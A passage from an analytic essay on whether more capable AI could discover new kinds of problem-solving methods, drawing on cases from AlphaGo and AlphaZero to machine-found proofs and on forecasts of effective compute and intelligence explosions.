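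These are only analogies, but the argument behind them is stronger. Some unknown possibilities are good for an agent and some are bad, but they don't cancel out if the agent can choose the good ones and avoid the bad ones. Suppose it has one familiar option worth 0 and ten unfamiliar ones, each equally likely to be worth +10 or −10. A random choice among the unfamiliar options is worth 0 on average. But an agent that can tell them apart will get 10 unless all ten are bad, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening, so its expected gain is about 9.99. This gain would be the same if the bad options were worth −1,000, because the agent would still avoid them. Uncertainty about what is possible should therefore raise our estimate of what a capable agent can achieve.

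The example works only if the agent can tell good options from bad ones before committing to them. Suppose that one new idea in a thousand is good, and that the agent's test passes every good idea and 1% of the bad ones. The agent will accept about ten bad ideas for every good one. Avestimehr and colleagues call this a contamination trap, and it gets worse as the easy discoveries run out, because good ideas become rarer while the test stays the same. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore much stronger for some activities than for others. The trap is hardly a problem in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof almost perfectly, but it could be a very large one for a new economic policy or a plan to win a war.

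Yudkowsky cautions that our physics may be wrong somewhere, but that doesn't make any particular error likely. New discoveries can also reveal new limits. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, didn't yet know that nothing can travel faster than light. He argues that if there were an easy way around this limit, aliens would probably have found it, and we might expect to have seen them by now. Similarly, the absence of time travellers suggests that even a superintelligence couldn't visit the past. He adds that unknown unknowns don't make it certain that a being slightly smarter than people could take over the universe in five seconds.

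### Could anything defeat the argument?

Yudkowsky adds a caveat about answering every proposed limit on a superintelligence by saying that it might think of something we haven't. This argument, he writes, seems as if it ought to be "impossible to defeat", and an argument that nothing can defeat is "insensitive to reality". It would sound just as good in a world where there was nothing left to think of, and Yudkowsky says he doesn't know how people in such a world could discover that they were in it. He says his own policy proposals don't depend on the answer, but concedes that this is not much comfort to someone whose proposals do.

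The mapped view has the same defect. If its defenders examine each new discovery only after it is made, and always conclude that it is a combination of familiar parts, nothing could count against their view.

Yudkowsky suggests testing theories about self-improving AI by turning each one into curves that relate effort to results, stating which past observations it rules out, and discarding the combinations that don't fit. Something similar might work for unknown unknowns. Before a new and stronger problem-solver attempts a set of problems, defenders of the mapped view could write down the families of methods they recognise, the rules for what belongs in each, and the best result they think each could achieve. Judges who don't know which solver produced which solution could then use those rules to sort the solutions.

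If 300 solutions in a row all fell within the listed families, we could be 95% confident that the solver goes outside them less than 1% of the time on problems like these, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. We would learn more by repeating the test with increasingly strong solvers. If unknown unknowns bring large returns to intelligence, the share of solutions outside the list should grow as the solvers improve, or the results should increasingly exceed the limits people wrote down. If the mapped view is right, neither should happen, however good the solvers get.

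Such a test would have the same limitation as Good-Turing estimation, because it covers only what the solvers can reach. With 300 problems, it would also probably miss a method that turns up once in 10,000, and that method might matter more than all the others together. Someone who expects the next great step in the history of minds to be like that could reasonably be unmoved by 300 ordinary solutions. But they would then have to say how rare they think the step is, and a large enough experiment could prove them wrong.

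## What machines have found that people had missed

No one has run quite that test, but in the past ten years machines have made discoveries in several fields that people had already searched for decades or centuries. For each discovery we can ask whether people had explored that region of solution space, whether the method was new in kind, and whether people could learn it afterwards. The answers can differ. For example, a region may be unexplored because nobody thought it worth searching, even if everything in it consists of familiar parts.

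### A Go move that experts had learned not to play

Go players take turns placing stones on a board of 361 points, each trying to surround more territory than the other. People have played the game for well over two thousand years. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone diagonally next to one of Lee's, on the fifth line from the edge. Players often use this move, called a shoulder hit, but usually nearer the edge, because they thought it gave away too much territory on the fifth line.

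AlphaGo included a network trained to predict human moves, which estimated the chance of a person playing move 37 at about 1 in 10,000. About 325 points were empty, so a beginner placing stones at random would have been about 30 times as likely to play the move as an expert. People had not explored moves like this because their training steered them away, though the move was a familiar type in an unfamiliar place. People could find such moves too. Two games later, Lee played a move that AlphaGo also rated at about 1 in 10,000, and he won the game.

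Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, measured how human play changed afterwards. They had KataGo, a later superhuman program, judge more than 5.8 million moves made by professionals from 1950 to 2021. If KataGo's preferred move gives a 52% chance of winning and the player's gives 49%, the player's move scores 97 out of 100. They counted a game as more novel the earlier it reached a sequence of moves nobody had played before.

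The quality of human play in Go had hardly changed in 66 years. After 2016 it rose sharply, and players began to depart from known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Before AlphaGo, novel moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves on average. Afterwards, novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, so the gap shrank to about 0.09 points.

The evidence suggests that players did more than memorise the programs' moves. About 60% of human moves differ from KataGo's choice, and those improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although there is little to memorise at that stage because 99% of games differ from all earlier games by move 21. Shin and colleagues also added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the records, dated just before AlphaGo's win so that copied moves would no longer count as new, and the rise in novelty hardly changed.

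It seems that players learned something general, though a before-and-after comparison can't show what. They may have absorbed the programs' ideas, or they may have used the programs to check their own. KataGo's evaluations are also imperfect, since even superhuman programs evidently leave parts of the game unexplored. In 2022 researchers trained another program to look for KataGo's weaknesses, and it found a way to win by encircling KataGo's groups of stones, a tactic any decent amateur would see through. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned the tactic and won 14 of 15 games against a top program without a computer's help.

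### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, not from human games, so it could have developed concepts unlike any that people use. Yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) found many strong correspondences between human concepts and the ones that emerged in its network during training.

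In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for chess ideas that people don't have. Their 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, describes the search in detail. AlphaZero's network turns each chess position into a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers fed it 17,184 positions from human games and as many from AlphaZero's own, and counted the independent directions in which each set varied. The raw positions varied about equally. In one of the network's late layers, the human positions covered 7,857 directions and AlphaZero's covered 8,269, so at least 412 directions occur in AlphaZero's games but not in the human ones. This hints at unfamiliar ideas, but a direction may not correspond to anything meaningful.

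To find directions that do, they took positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. AlphaZero considers many lines of play before it chooses one. The researchers looked for a direction along which the chosen line consistently scored higher than the rejected ones, and which used as few of the network's numbers as possible. Each candidate then had to pass two tests:

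- A weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero that did not know the idea had to learn it from examples. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates.
- The directions found in AlphaZero's games had to describe the idea better than those found in human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

About 1.7% of the candidates survived. Four leading grandmasters, including former world champions, then tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated the surviving ideas, studied AlphaZero's choices in such positions, and finally tried new positions. In one example, most players would capture with a rook on the side of the board where the fight is. AlphaZero instead makes a quiet queen move and regroups its pieces on the other side, which is the only plan that keeps its advantage.

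All four grandmasters found AlphaZero's moves more often after the lesson. This is close to the teaching experiment that would tell a closed idea from a difficult one, and these ideas turned out not to be closed. But all four players received the lesson, so we can't tell how much they would have improved from practice alone. The first filter also let through only ideas that a weaker network could pick up from examples, which makes the study a poor guide to whether AlphaZero has any that people could never learn. (The 97.6% is not an estimate of those. Many of the rejected candidates were probably familiar ideas, or quirks of a single position.)

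As for whether the ideas were new in kind, Schut and colleagues report that they often combine ordinary chess concepts in ways that go against traditional principles. The researchers suspect that people learn which concepts matter in which positions and then stop considering the others. That would also explain why people had missed move 37.

### How small networks add on a clock

Researchers can find a direction that matters in a chess network without knowing how the network computes it. For some very small networks, though, they have worked out the whole algorithm. The best-known example is addition on a clock, where 9 + 5 is 2 because the count starts again at 12. A person adds the numbers and subtracts 12. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues published an analysis of a small network that had learned to do clock addition with 113 hours, using a quite different method.

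The network treats each number as an angle. On a 12-hour clock 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Together they make 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, or 2 o'clock. The network stores only the sine and cosine of each angle, so it combines them using an identity from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

It then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The right answer scores 1, but on a 113-hour clock the answers next to it score 0.998. The network therefore does the same calculation at once on several dials that turn at different speeds, and only the right answer scores highly on all of them.

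Few people would have designed this method for such an easy task. Soon afterwards Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found networks that seemed to use another method, averaging the two points on the dial instead of multiplying sines and cosines. But in 2025 Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued that these different-looking solutions share one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets us identify a number from 0 to 34 by its remainders after division by 5 and by 7. If the remainders are 3 and 2, for example, the number must be 23. In the networks, each dial narrows the answer down to a group of candidates, and only one candidate belongs to every group.

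If networks that look different keep turning out to use the same algorithm, and people have known its mathematics for centuries, then there may be fewer kinds of method than there seem to be. This is some of the most direct evidence for the mapped view. But clock addition is so symmetrical that it may allow only a few efficient methods, and most problems are less symmetrical. Researchers are also more likely to recognise methods that use mathematics they know. They identified this algorithm because they knew trigonometry. If the network had used mathematics that nobody has invented, they would probably have failed to understand it and moved on to another network.

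### Programs that search for algorithms

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, is designed to search for new algorithms. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores the results, and the best programs become the starting points for the next round. Its best-known discovery is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The standard method takes 64, and Strassen's method applied twice takes 49. Applied repeatedly to matrices with 1,024 rows, the new method takes about 255 million multiplications, compared with about 282 million for Strassen's.

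Everyone in the field knew the question, but the number of possibilities made it hard to answer. A method of this type is a table of 48 × 48 = 2,304 coefficients, and nearly every way of filling in the table fails. AlphaEvolve improved a program that searches for such tables, and that program found the 48 products, which anyone can check by multiplying out. The method belongs to the same family as Strassen's, and people could work with it straight away. Within weeks, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic had transformed it into one that doesn't need complex numbers.

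A new rule for *learning* could matter more, because a better way to acquire skills would help with many tasks at once. In 2025, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Nature* a machine-discovered rule for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Under a typical human-designed rule, the program predicts its future reward and then corrects the prediction based on what happens next. The team made the rule itself a neural network, had many agents use it to learn to play games, and repeatedly adjusted it so that the agents ended up with higher scores. The agents also produced extra predictions to which nobody had assigned a meaning, and the rule determined what the agents should predict.

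The resulting rule did better than the human-designed ones on the 57 Atari games used in the search and on 16 games the search had not used. The researchers found that it corrects earlier predictions partly by using later ones, which people have done in reinforcement learning for decades. A less familiar finding was that the extra predictions changed shortly before important events, such as a large reward, and carried information about them that the standard predictions lacked.

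Of these discoveries, this one comes closest to a component people had no name for. They can run it and describe roughly what it responds to, but they can't yet write it as a short formula with a reason for each term. However, people had decided what inputs and outputs the rule could have, so the search couldn't have found a way of learning that didn't fit this format.

### The unit distance problem

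In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points, among n points in a plane, can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid can contain many such pairs. Around any grid point, the circle of radius √5 passes through 8 others, because 5 = 1² + 2². A radius of √65 (65 = 5 × 13) gives 16, and √1105 (1105 = 5 × 13 × 17) gives 32. One can choose a distance with many such neighbours and shrink the grid until that distance is one unit. The number of unit distances then grows slightly faster than n, but more slowly than n^1.01 or any other fixed power of n with an exponent above 1. Erdős believed that no arrangement could do much better.

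On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had found arrangements that disprove the unit distance conjecture. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* calls this the first historically significant proof by an AI model. Nine mathematicians simplified and discussed the proof in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues).

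A grid point (a, b) corresponds to the number a + b√−1, so the grid is itself a number system, and the obvious way to generalise it is to use a more elaborate one. Will Sawin explains that this looks hopeless because fixing any such system and letting the region of points grow, as Erdős did, only gives Erdős's bound again. The model instead kept the region and the primes fixed and let the number system grow more elaborate without limit. The first explicit exponent in the mathematicians' version is only about 1 + 6 × 10^−38, so n would need about 5 × 10^36 digits before the extra factor reached two. But any exponent above 1 refutes the conjecture, and people substantially improved the result within weeks.

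Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, lists four things that had to coincide for a person to find this. A good mathematician had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős believed, be convinced that other number systems were worth the effort, and know the relevant part of number theory. If each were true of one suitable mathematician in ten, independently, all four would be true of one in 10,000. Luo and Evans found that scientific papers very rarely fill gaps that require combining four concepts, and this looks like a case of the same thing.

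Jacob Tsimerman came close when he tried to build a counterexample from number systems of limited complexity. He had considered letting the complexity grow, but it seemed "a very scary dynamic" that often fails. Timothy Gowers, who had also thought a little about the problem, had never considered trying to disprove it. By contrast, Arul Shankar notes that most of the model's recorded reasoning went into attempts at a counterexample.

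The region was therefore almost unexplored, but the ideas in it can be traced to papers from the 1960s, 2007 and 2021, and Shankar calls the result "a very 'human' proof". Melanie Matchett Wood thinks that if the same experts had met a month earlier to look for a counterexample, and had spent as long looking as they did reading the AI's counterexample, they would have found one. Tsimerman warns that this is easier to believe after the fact, and Wood adds that nobody had any particular reason to assemble such a group.

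People also learned the method well enough to use it elsewhere. Bloom and three others applied related techniques to the sum-product conjecture. If one adds the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 4 in pairs, repeats allowed, there are 7 different sums, and if one multiplies them there are 9 different products. The conjecture was that no large set of numbers can keep both counts small. Bloom and colleagues found sets of real numbers for which both grow more slowly than expected, though the question for whole numbers is still open. In a footnote to *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (OpenAI), the company lists four more papers that build on the disproof. (One of them assumes the strict version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which has since turned out to be false.)

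### How many hints would an expert need?

"A very human proof" is only an impression. Gowers, who leads a research group on automatic theorem proving, suggests a way to make such judgements more exact. Imagine the shortest series of hints with which an expert could reconstruct the proof. If the hints take k bits and the expert then needs time t to finish, the difficulty of the proof is roughly

2^k + t

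because an expert without the hints could try all 2^k possibilities. This is much like Levin's universal search, with an expert in place of the machine that runs the programs.

For the unit distance problem, the first hint might be "look for a counterexample". This is one bit if counted as a choice between two options, but Gowers would count it as more because hardly anyone expected a counterexample to exist. The second hint is to generalise the best known construction. Sawin proposed a third, trying number systems of increasing complexity while keeping the primes small. These three might not be quite enough, but Gowers guesses that the full list is fairly short. He thinks Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof for a related Erdős problem, about the number of *different* distances, would need a much longer list because it used several surprising ideas.

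Gowers at first misheard the news and spent an evening believing that AI had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it was a disproof, because a machine might find a counterexample by trying many things without deep insight. He didn't expect the relief to last, and predicted that AI would solve problems that would be hard to dismiss as easier than they had looked.

On this account, people and machines differ in degree, by how long a series of hints each can do without. An idea new in kind would presumably appear as a hint that nobody could shorten. The hint "Generalise the construction" is short only because mathematicians already know the move, and someone who lacked the concept would need the whole explanation. Gowers's measure could in principle detect such ideas, but it is still a sketch, and nobody has calculated it for a real proof.

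### Ten results and a weaker Riemann hypothesis

The *Ten advances* appeared on 1 August 2026. They include better limits on how densely spheres can pack in high-dimensional space and new lower bounds on how much computation the permanent requires. OpenAI estimates that finding all ten solutions took about $2,000 of computing at its usual prices.

One of them continued the work of Henry Yuen, a specialist in quantum computing. Two players who can't communicate each get a question from a referee and have to give answers that fit together. Suppose their best strategy wins three times in four. If the referee plays n rounds at once, the players can link their answers across rounds, which can raise their chance of winning every round above (3/4)^n. It is especially hard to say how far above when the players share entangled quantum particles. In 2016 Yuen proved that the chance must fall at least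 as fast as some power of 1/n. OpenAI's model proved that it falls exponentially.

In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026), Yuen says that the proof starts where the 2016 paper left off and gets further with techniques that are "probably known, in some collective fashion", to specialists in other branches of mathematics. So this too was a new combination of known techniques. The calculations might take an afternoon to check, but Yuen did not understand why anyone would have tried this approach, or what else it might prove. The model's account of its own reasoning was little help because it made a leap at the crucial step. Evidently, an expert can know all the parts of an argument, or know whom to ask about them, and still lack the idea that connects them.

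The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about how regularly prime numbers occur. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a standard formula gives about 78,628, which is 130 too many. If the hypothesis is true, the error for primes up to x never grows much faster than √x, which is 1,000 when x is a million. The quasi-Riemann hypothesis requires only that the error stay below some fixed power of x with an exponent less than 1, even x^0.999. Nobody had proved even that until October 2026, when OpenAI published a proof by one of its models.

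Number theorists have since worked through the proof. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), mathematicians had long expected that a proof would need new concepts, but this one needed none. It draws partly on the techniques of Alexander Dunn, who calls it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". So the people who knew those ideas best had misjudged what could be done with them, as complexity theorists did with memory.

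In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, published in early December 2026, the LessWrong writer djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and machines had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a whole year was four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples, which disprove a conjecture, made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

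That should reduce Gowers's relief, but the count would be 32 whether the methods were clever combinations of known techniques or new ways of thinking. It also leaves out the failures. Quanta Magazine reports that in May a DeepMind agent solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, at a few hundred dollars a problem. The other 344 might have needed more time, better combinations of known techniques or something new in kind, and we can't learn which from a list of successes.

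### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude. The release consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, with no paper to explain the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes several independent checks, all of which the proof passed. The proof is therefore correct, but at first nobody outside the project could follow it.

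Alpöge had said that a written version would run to more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge admitted a few days later that this figure was a joke, that most of the length was probably unnecessary, and that the real figure was about 60,000 pages. Alpöge had decided to "lengthmaxx" because nothing readable was going to come of it anyway.

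Volunteers tried to shorten the code by deleting whatever the final theorem didn't use. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, a report by the Chinese outlet QbitAI, says this removed only about 8% and the trimmed version never compiled. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. Jay converts this to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics by scaling down from 250,000 pages. Scaling down from 60,000 instead gives about 310.

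So the proof's length was mostly not what made it hard to follow, or at least not for long. Jay reports that the final argument took up only 6.6% of the original. The rest developed the tools for it, many of which were established theories that nobody had yet translated into Lean. Mathematicians have coped with longer proofs. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry, fills more than 10,000 pages in hundreds of papers, and its specialists understand how it works.

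Sernau's team also released a more readable edition of the proof, with explanations, that is about four times as long as the compact one. Understanding a proof seems to depend less on its length than on whether the reader can see why each step is there.

### A chain of a thousand steps

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length from Alpöge's announcement, which gives some idea of the argument. The argument descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov published in 1969 for a similar question about equations in finite number systems. To find an upper limit on the number of solutions, Stepanov built a polynomial that is zero many times at each one, in the sense that (x − 3)² is zero twice at 3. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting these repeats, so if it is zero 50 times at every solution, there can be at most 20 solutions.

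Differentiating the polynomial reveals its repeated zeros, but nobody knows a useful way to differentiate whole numbers such as primes. The new proof imitates repetition with a chain of theta lifts, which are standard operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. To study the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, or a thousand lifts for primes up to a million. Alpöge thought this would make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", but also asked "what else could it be?"

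Much of this sounds like the earlier cases. Stepanov's method and theta lifts are both more than fifty years old. Torres's *No. 035* (2026) collects reactions to the proof, including the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's remark that it draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The startling step was to let something that people would have kept small grow without limit, as the unit distance proof did with its number systems. Alpöge also supplied the starting point, which was to combine two ideas from a simpler setting. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says that, unlike other recent AI results, this one seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding it.

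But several experts told Quanta Magazine that the outline makes no sense to them, and one wrote that it reads as if an insane person had written it. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide to the proof with the help of three AI systems. The second version, dated 22 November, derives the Riemann hypothesis from one central inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements in classical terms, none of which it proves outright. The part that people could explain was therefore the part furthest from whatever Claude had contributed.

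It is too early to conclude that people cannot understand the central idea. When Grigori Perelman posted a proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, experts took about three years to work through it, even though Perelman was available to answer questions in the ordinary language of the subject. The Riemann proof is two weeks old. On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians attended a talk on it at Cambridge's mathematics department by the number theorist Jack Thorne, which prompted Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Scott Aaronson, whom Torres also cites, expects that distilling the ideas will take years.

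According to Torres, Terence Tao places the proof, which existed only in Lean, at the opposite end of a range from proofs that people can read. The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof should be intelligible and shareable because it is supposed to let mathematicians see for themselves why a theorem is true. A formal proof can be perfectly valid without doing this. In the past this rarely happened, because people had to grasp the main ideas to find a proof at all.

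Their account fits what Yuen missed in the quantum result, and it is a good reason not to regard work on the Riemann hypothesis as finished. But "empty" seems too strong, because the theorem is true and people can rely on everything that follows from it. A proof can also become easier to understand. Cardano's formula produced square roots of negative numbers long before anyone could make sense of them, and the Lean code became far easier to study in five days. If number theorists can eventually use long chains of theta lifts on problems that Claude has not solved, as Bloom and colleagues used the unit distance method, then the idea was only difficult. If they are still running the code decades from now and understand no better than today why it works, that would be the first serious evidence of a method that people can possess but can't learn.

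## What each view implies for forecasts of AI

People who have to plan for AI can't wait decades to see whether number theorists come to understand Claude's proof, and the two views lead to different forecasts. On the mapped view, AI improves because developers give familiar kinds of method more computing power, more data, faster chips and better engineering. Forecasters can measure most of these and extend the trends. On the unexplored-space view, the same trends apply, but someone might also find a method that isn't part of any of them.

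*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), divides the subject in much the same way. It describes four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence: larger scale, new paradigms, groups of cooperating AI agents, and AI that improves AI. Forecasters can fit a model to past data only for scale. The report calls predicting a true change of paradigm "near impossible".

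One forecast of scale combines three trends. Each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, companies spend about 2.5 times as much, and better algorithms get about 3 times as much out of each computation. Multiplied together, these give yearly growth of about 11 times, rounded down to 10 in the forecast. Forecasters call the combined quantity effective compute, because better algorithms have the same effect as extra chips. If the trends lasted another decade, effective compute would grow ten-billion-fold.

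On the mapped view, gains should shrink as methods approach known limits. Merge sort, for example, is so close to the proven minimum number of comparisons that no future mind sorting 1,000 items by comparison can save more than 5% of them. François Chollet thinks intelligence has a similar bound and that people are close to it. Since machines would use familiar kinds of method, people could also in principle follow whatever they did.

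On the unexplored-space view, only proven limits can be trusted. Limits that experts infer from the methods they know, such as the Exponential Time Hypothesis, may be overturned without warning. Forecasts should therefore give more probability to extreme outcomes, especially at the upper end if Yudkowsky is right that a capable agent can pick out the good surprises and avoid the bad ones.

### Sudden gains

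Some gains that look sudden are gradual. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task about 1% of the time. At 95% per step it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time. If researchers record only completed tasks, steady improvement on the steps looks like a leap. Genewein and colleagues mention research suggesting that at least some of the "emergent" abilities of large models result from how researchers measure them.

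A real acceleration could come from AI that improves AI, a process known as an intelligence explosion if it becomes fast enough. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) starts from the usual model,

dA/dt = k × A^r

where A is AI's capability, t is time, and k and r are constants. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is greater than 1, A reaches infinity at a definite date, so the model must fail before then. The paper argues that such growth is harder to achieve than it looks, because each round of improvement takes time. If every round takes three months and doubles A, then A grows 16-fold a year for as long as the process lasts. To fit infinitely many rounds into a finite time, each would have to be much shorter than the last, for example three months, then six weeks, then three weeks. At some point developers could shorten them no further.

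In many recent models, A stands for efficiency, which determines how many AI workers of the same quality a given number of chips can support. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore calls the result a labour explosion. This is consistent with the mapped view, because it involves nothing new in kind. The unexplored-space view also allows a different sort of jump, in which one discovery greatly improves what a single system can do, without accelerating progress beforehand to give warning.

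### How far away are the limits?

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate how much AI could improve in a decade. They expect the largest training runs to grow by another factor of about 10,000 before power supplies and other constraints stop them. If algorithms keep improving in proportion to computing, as they have so far, that adds a factor of 1,000. The computing available for running finished models could also grow 10,000-fold. Together, the three factors would multiply the total research effort of AI by 10^11, or a hundred billion.

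That estimate leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up its own development. MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is a roughly even chance that automated research would accelerate software progress, even without more chips. In that case, they multiply the estimate by another factor of a million. They give the total as 10^16 in the text, but the separate factors multiply to 10^17, the figure in their summary table.

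Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates the total room for improvement with no deadline:

| Source of improvement | Room left | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 10^12 | Brains learn 10^5 times as efficiently as a large AI model, and the best software could beat brains by a further 10^4 to 10^10 |
| Chip design | 10^6 | Chips approach Landauer's limit, the least energy needed to erase one bit of information |
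| Chip production with energy available on Earth | 10^5 | AI's share of electricity grows 100-fold, and solar power increases the energy supply 3,000-fold |
| Chip production with all the Sun's energy | 10^14 | Collectors in space capture the Sun's entire output |

Software, chip design and production on Earth together give a factor of 10^23. Using all the Sun's energy raises the total to 10^32. People on either side can use the estimates for chips because they rest mainly on physics. However, a computer that never erased information could in principle escape Landauer's limit.

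The software estimate is much less secure. It assumes that a person's learning up to adulthood requires about 10^24 operations and that training GPT-6, then a future model, would require 10^29. If the two were equally capable, the brain would be 10^5 times as efficient, and its existence shows that this much improvement is possible. The estimate of gains beyond the brain is mostly guesswork. In a discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, one of the paper's authors explains that the method was to interview people about how software might surpass the brain, ask them to guess the size of the gains, and have others review the results. The author grants that the true uncertainty is far wider than the paper's model allows, so very dramatic explosions deserve more probability.

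The figure of 10^11 depends on the mapped view holding for at least the next decade, because it comes from extending existing trends until they meet known obstacles. The larger figures require algorithms that nobody has written yet, so they depend on much of solution space being unexplored. But they express whatever researchers find there as an equivalent amount of extra computing, so even these discoveries would be a difference in degree.

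Effective compute is a poor measure of some discoveries. In the puzzle of the 100 lamps, replacing trial and error with elimination reduces the computation by a factor of about 10^24, twice as many orders of magnitude as Forethought allows for all future software improvements. With 120 switches, the factor is nearly 10^30. Elimination helps with only certain problems, whereas the gains in the table are supposed to apply broadly. But when an idea's benefit grows with the size of the problem, it isn't equivalent to any fixed increase in computing power. If someone found a broadly useful idea of this kind, these totals would not capture its effect.

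Even the past trend in software may be less smooth than it looks. Genewein and colleagues attribute it largely to many small changes, while Gundlach and colleagues trace most of the gain in language models to the transformer. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of the progress might come from better data, and much of the measured gain from a few changes that help more at larger scales. The trend could continue without any great discovery, as the mapped view predicts, if better data or many small changes drive it. But if a few large changes drive it, progress over the next decade depends heavily on whether someone finds another.

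The world may be too unpredictable for extra intelligence to help much. Neil Lawrence argues that errors build up in any forecast until, past some horizon, more computing is no use. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, accepts that there is such a limit but sees no sign that people are close to it. In one forecasting tournament, the best volunteers predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away, probably without considering vastly more factors. According to the psychologist Gary Klein, people's mental simulations usually involve no more than about three causes and six steps, and a machine could handle far more. Human intelligence is also limited by the width of the birth canal and the brain's need for energy, and it would be a strange coincidence if more intelligence stopped being useful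 at exactly the level these allow.

Sotala concludes that AI might master subjects that are currently too hard for people. Sotala still expects this AI to form roughly human-like mental representations, because human experts already learn to pick out the smallest set of clues that tells them how to act. Sotala assumes only that the AI has more memory, more streams of attention and faster learning, so someone who holds the mapped view can accept the argument.

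### A simple model of the unknown

Let u be the probability that there is an undiscovered class of problem-solving methods that would give a mind a large advantage at many tasks. Let f be the probability that people or machines find it within ten years if it exists. The probability that they find it in that time is then u × f. For example, if u = 0.5 and f = 0.2, it is 10%, though nobody knows the true values.

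If ten years pass without a find, the region is less likely to exist, but not by much:

new u = u × (1 − f) / (1 − u × f) = 0.4 / 0.9 ≈ 0.44

It would take ten such decades to bring u below 0.1. After one decade, someone who started at 0.9 would drop only to 0.88, and someone who started at 0.1 would drop to 0.08. Two people can therefore watch the same ten years of research and still disagree almost as much as they did before.

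A 10% chance of discovering a new kind of problem solving hardly changes the most likely outcome, but it can account for most of the probability of extreme outcomes. Suppose that, on trends alone, AI has a 1% chance of reaching some extreme level of capability within ten years, and that such a discovery would raise this to 50%. The overall chance is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%, nearly six times the chance based on trends alone.

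Faster research would raise f. If the search went k times as fast, ten years would contain k decades of searching at the old rate, and f would be 1 − 0.8^k:

| Speed of search | f | Chance of a find in ten years | u after ten years without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as now | 20% | 10% | 0.44 |
| 3 times as fast | 49% | 24% | 0.34 |
| 10 times as fast | 89% | 45% | 0.10 |

Faster research makes a discovery more likely and a failure to find one more informative. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, which matches the last row. That would take much more than ten times the research effort, because researchers working at the same time often duplicate one another's work. On their assumptions, an immediate tenfold acceleration requires 21.5 times the effort. Ideas also get harder to find, so maintaining that pace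 for ten years would require the effort to grow about 600-fold.

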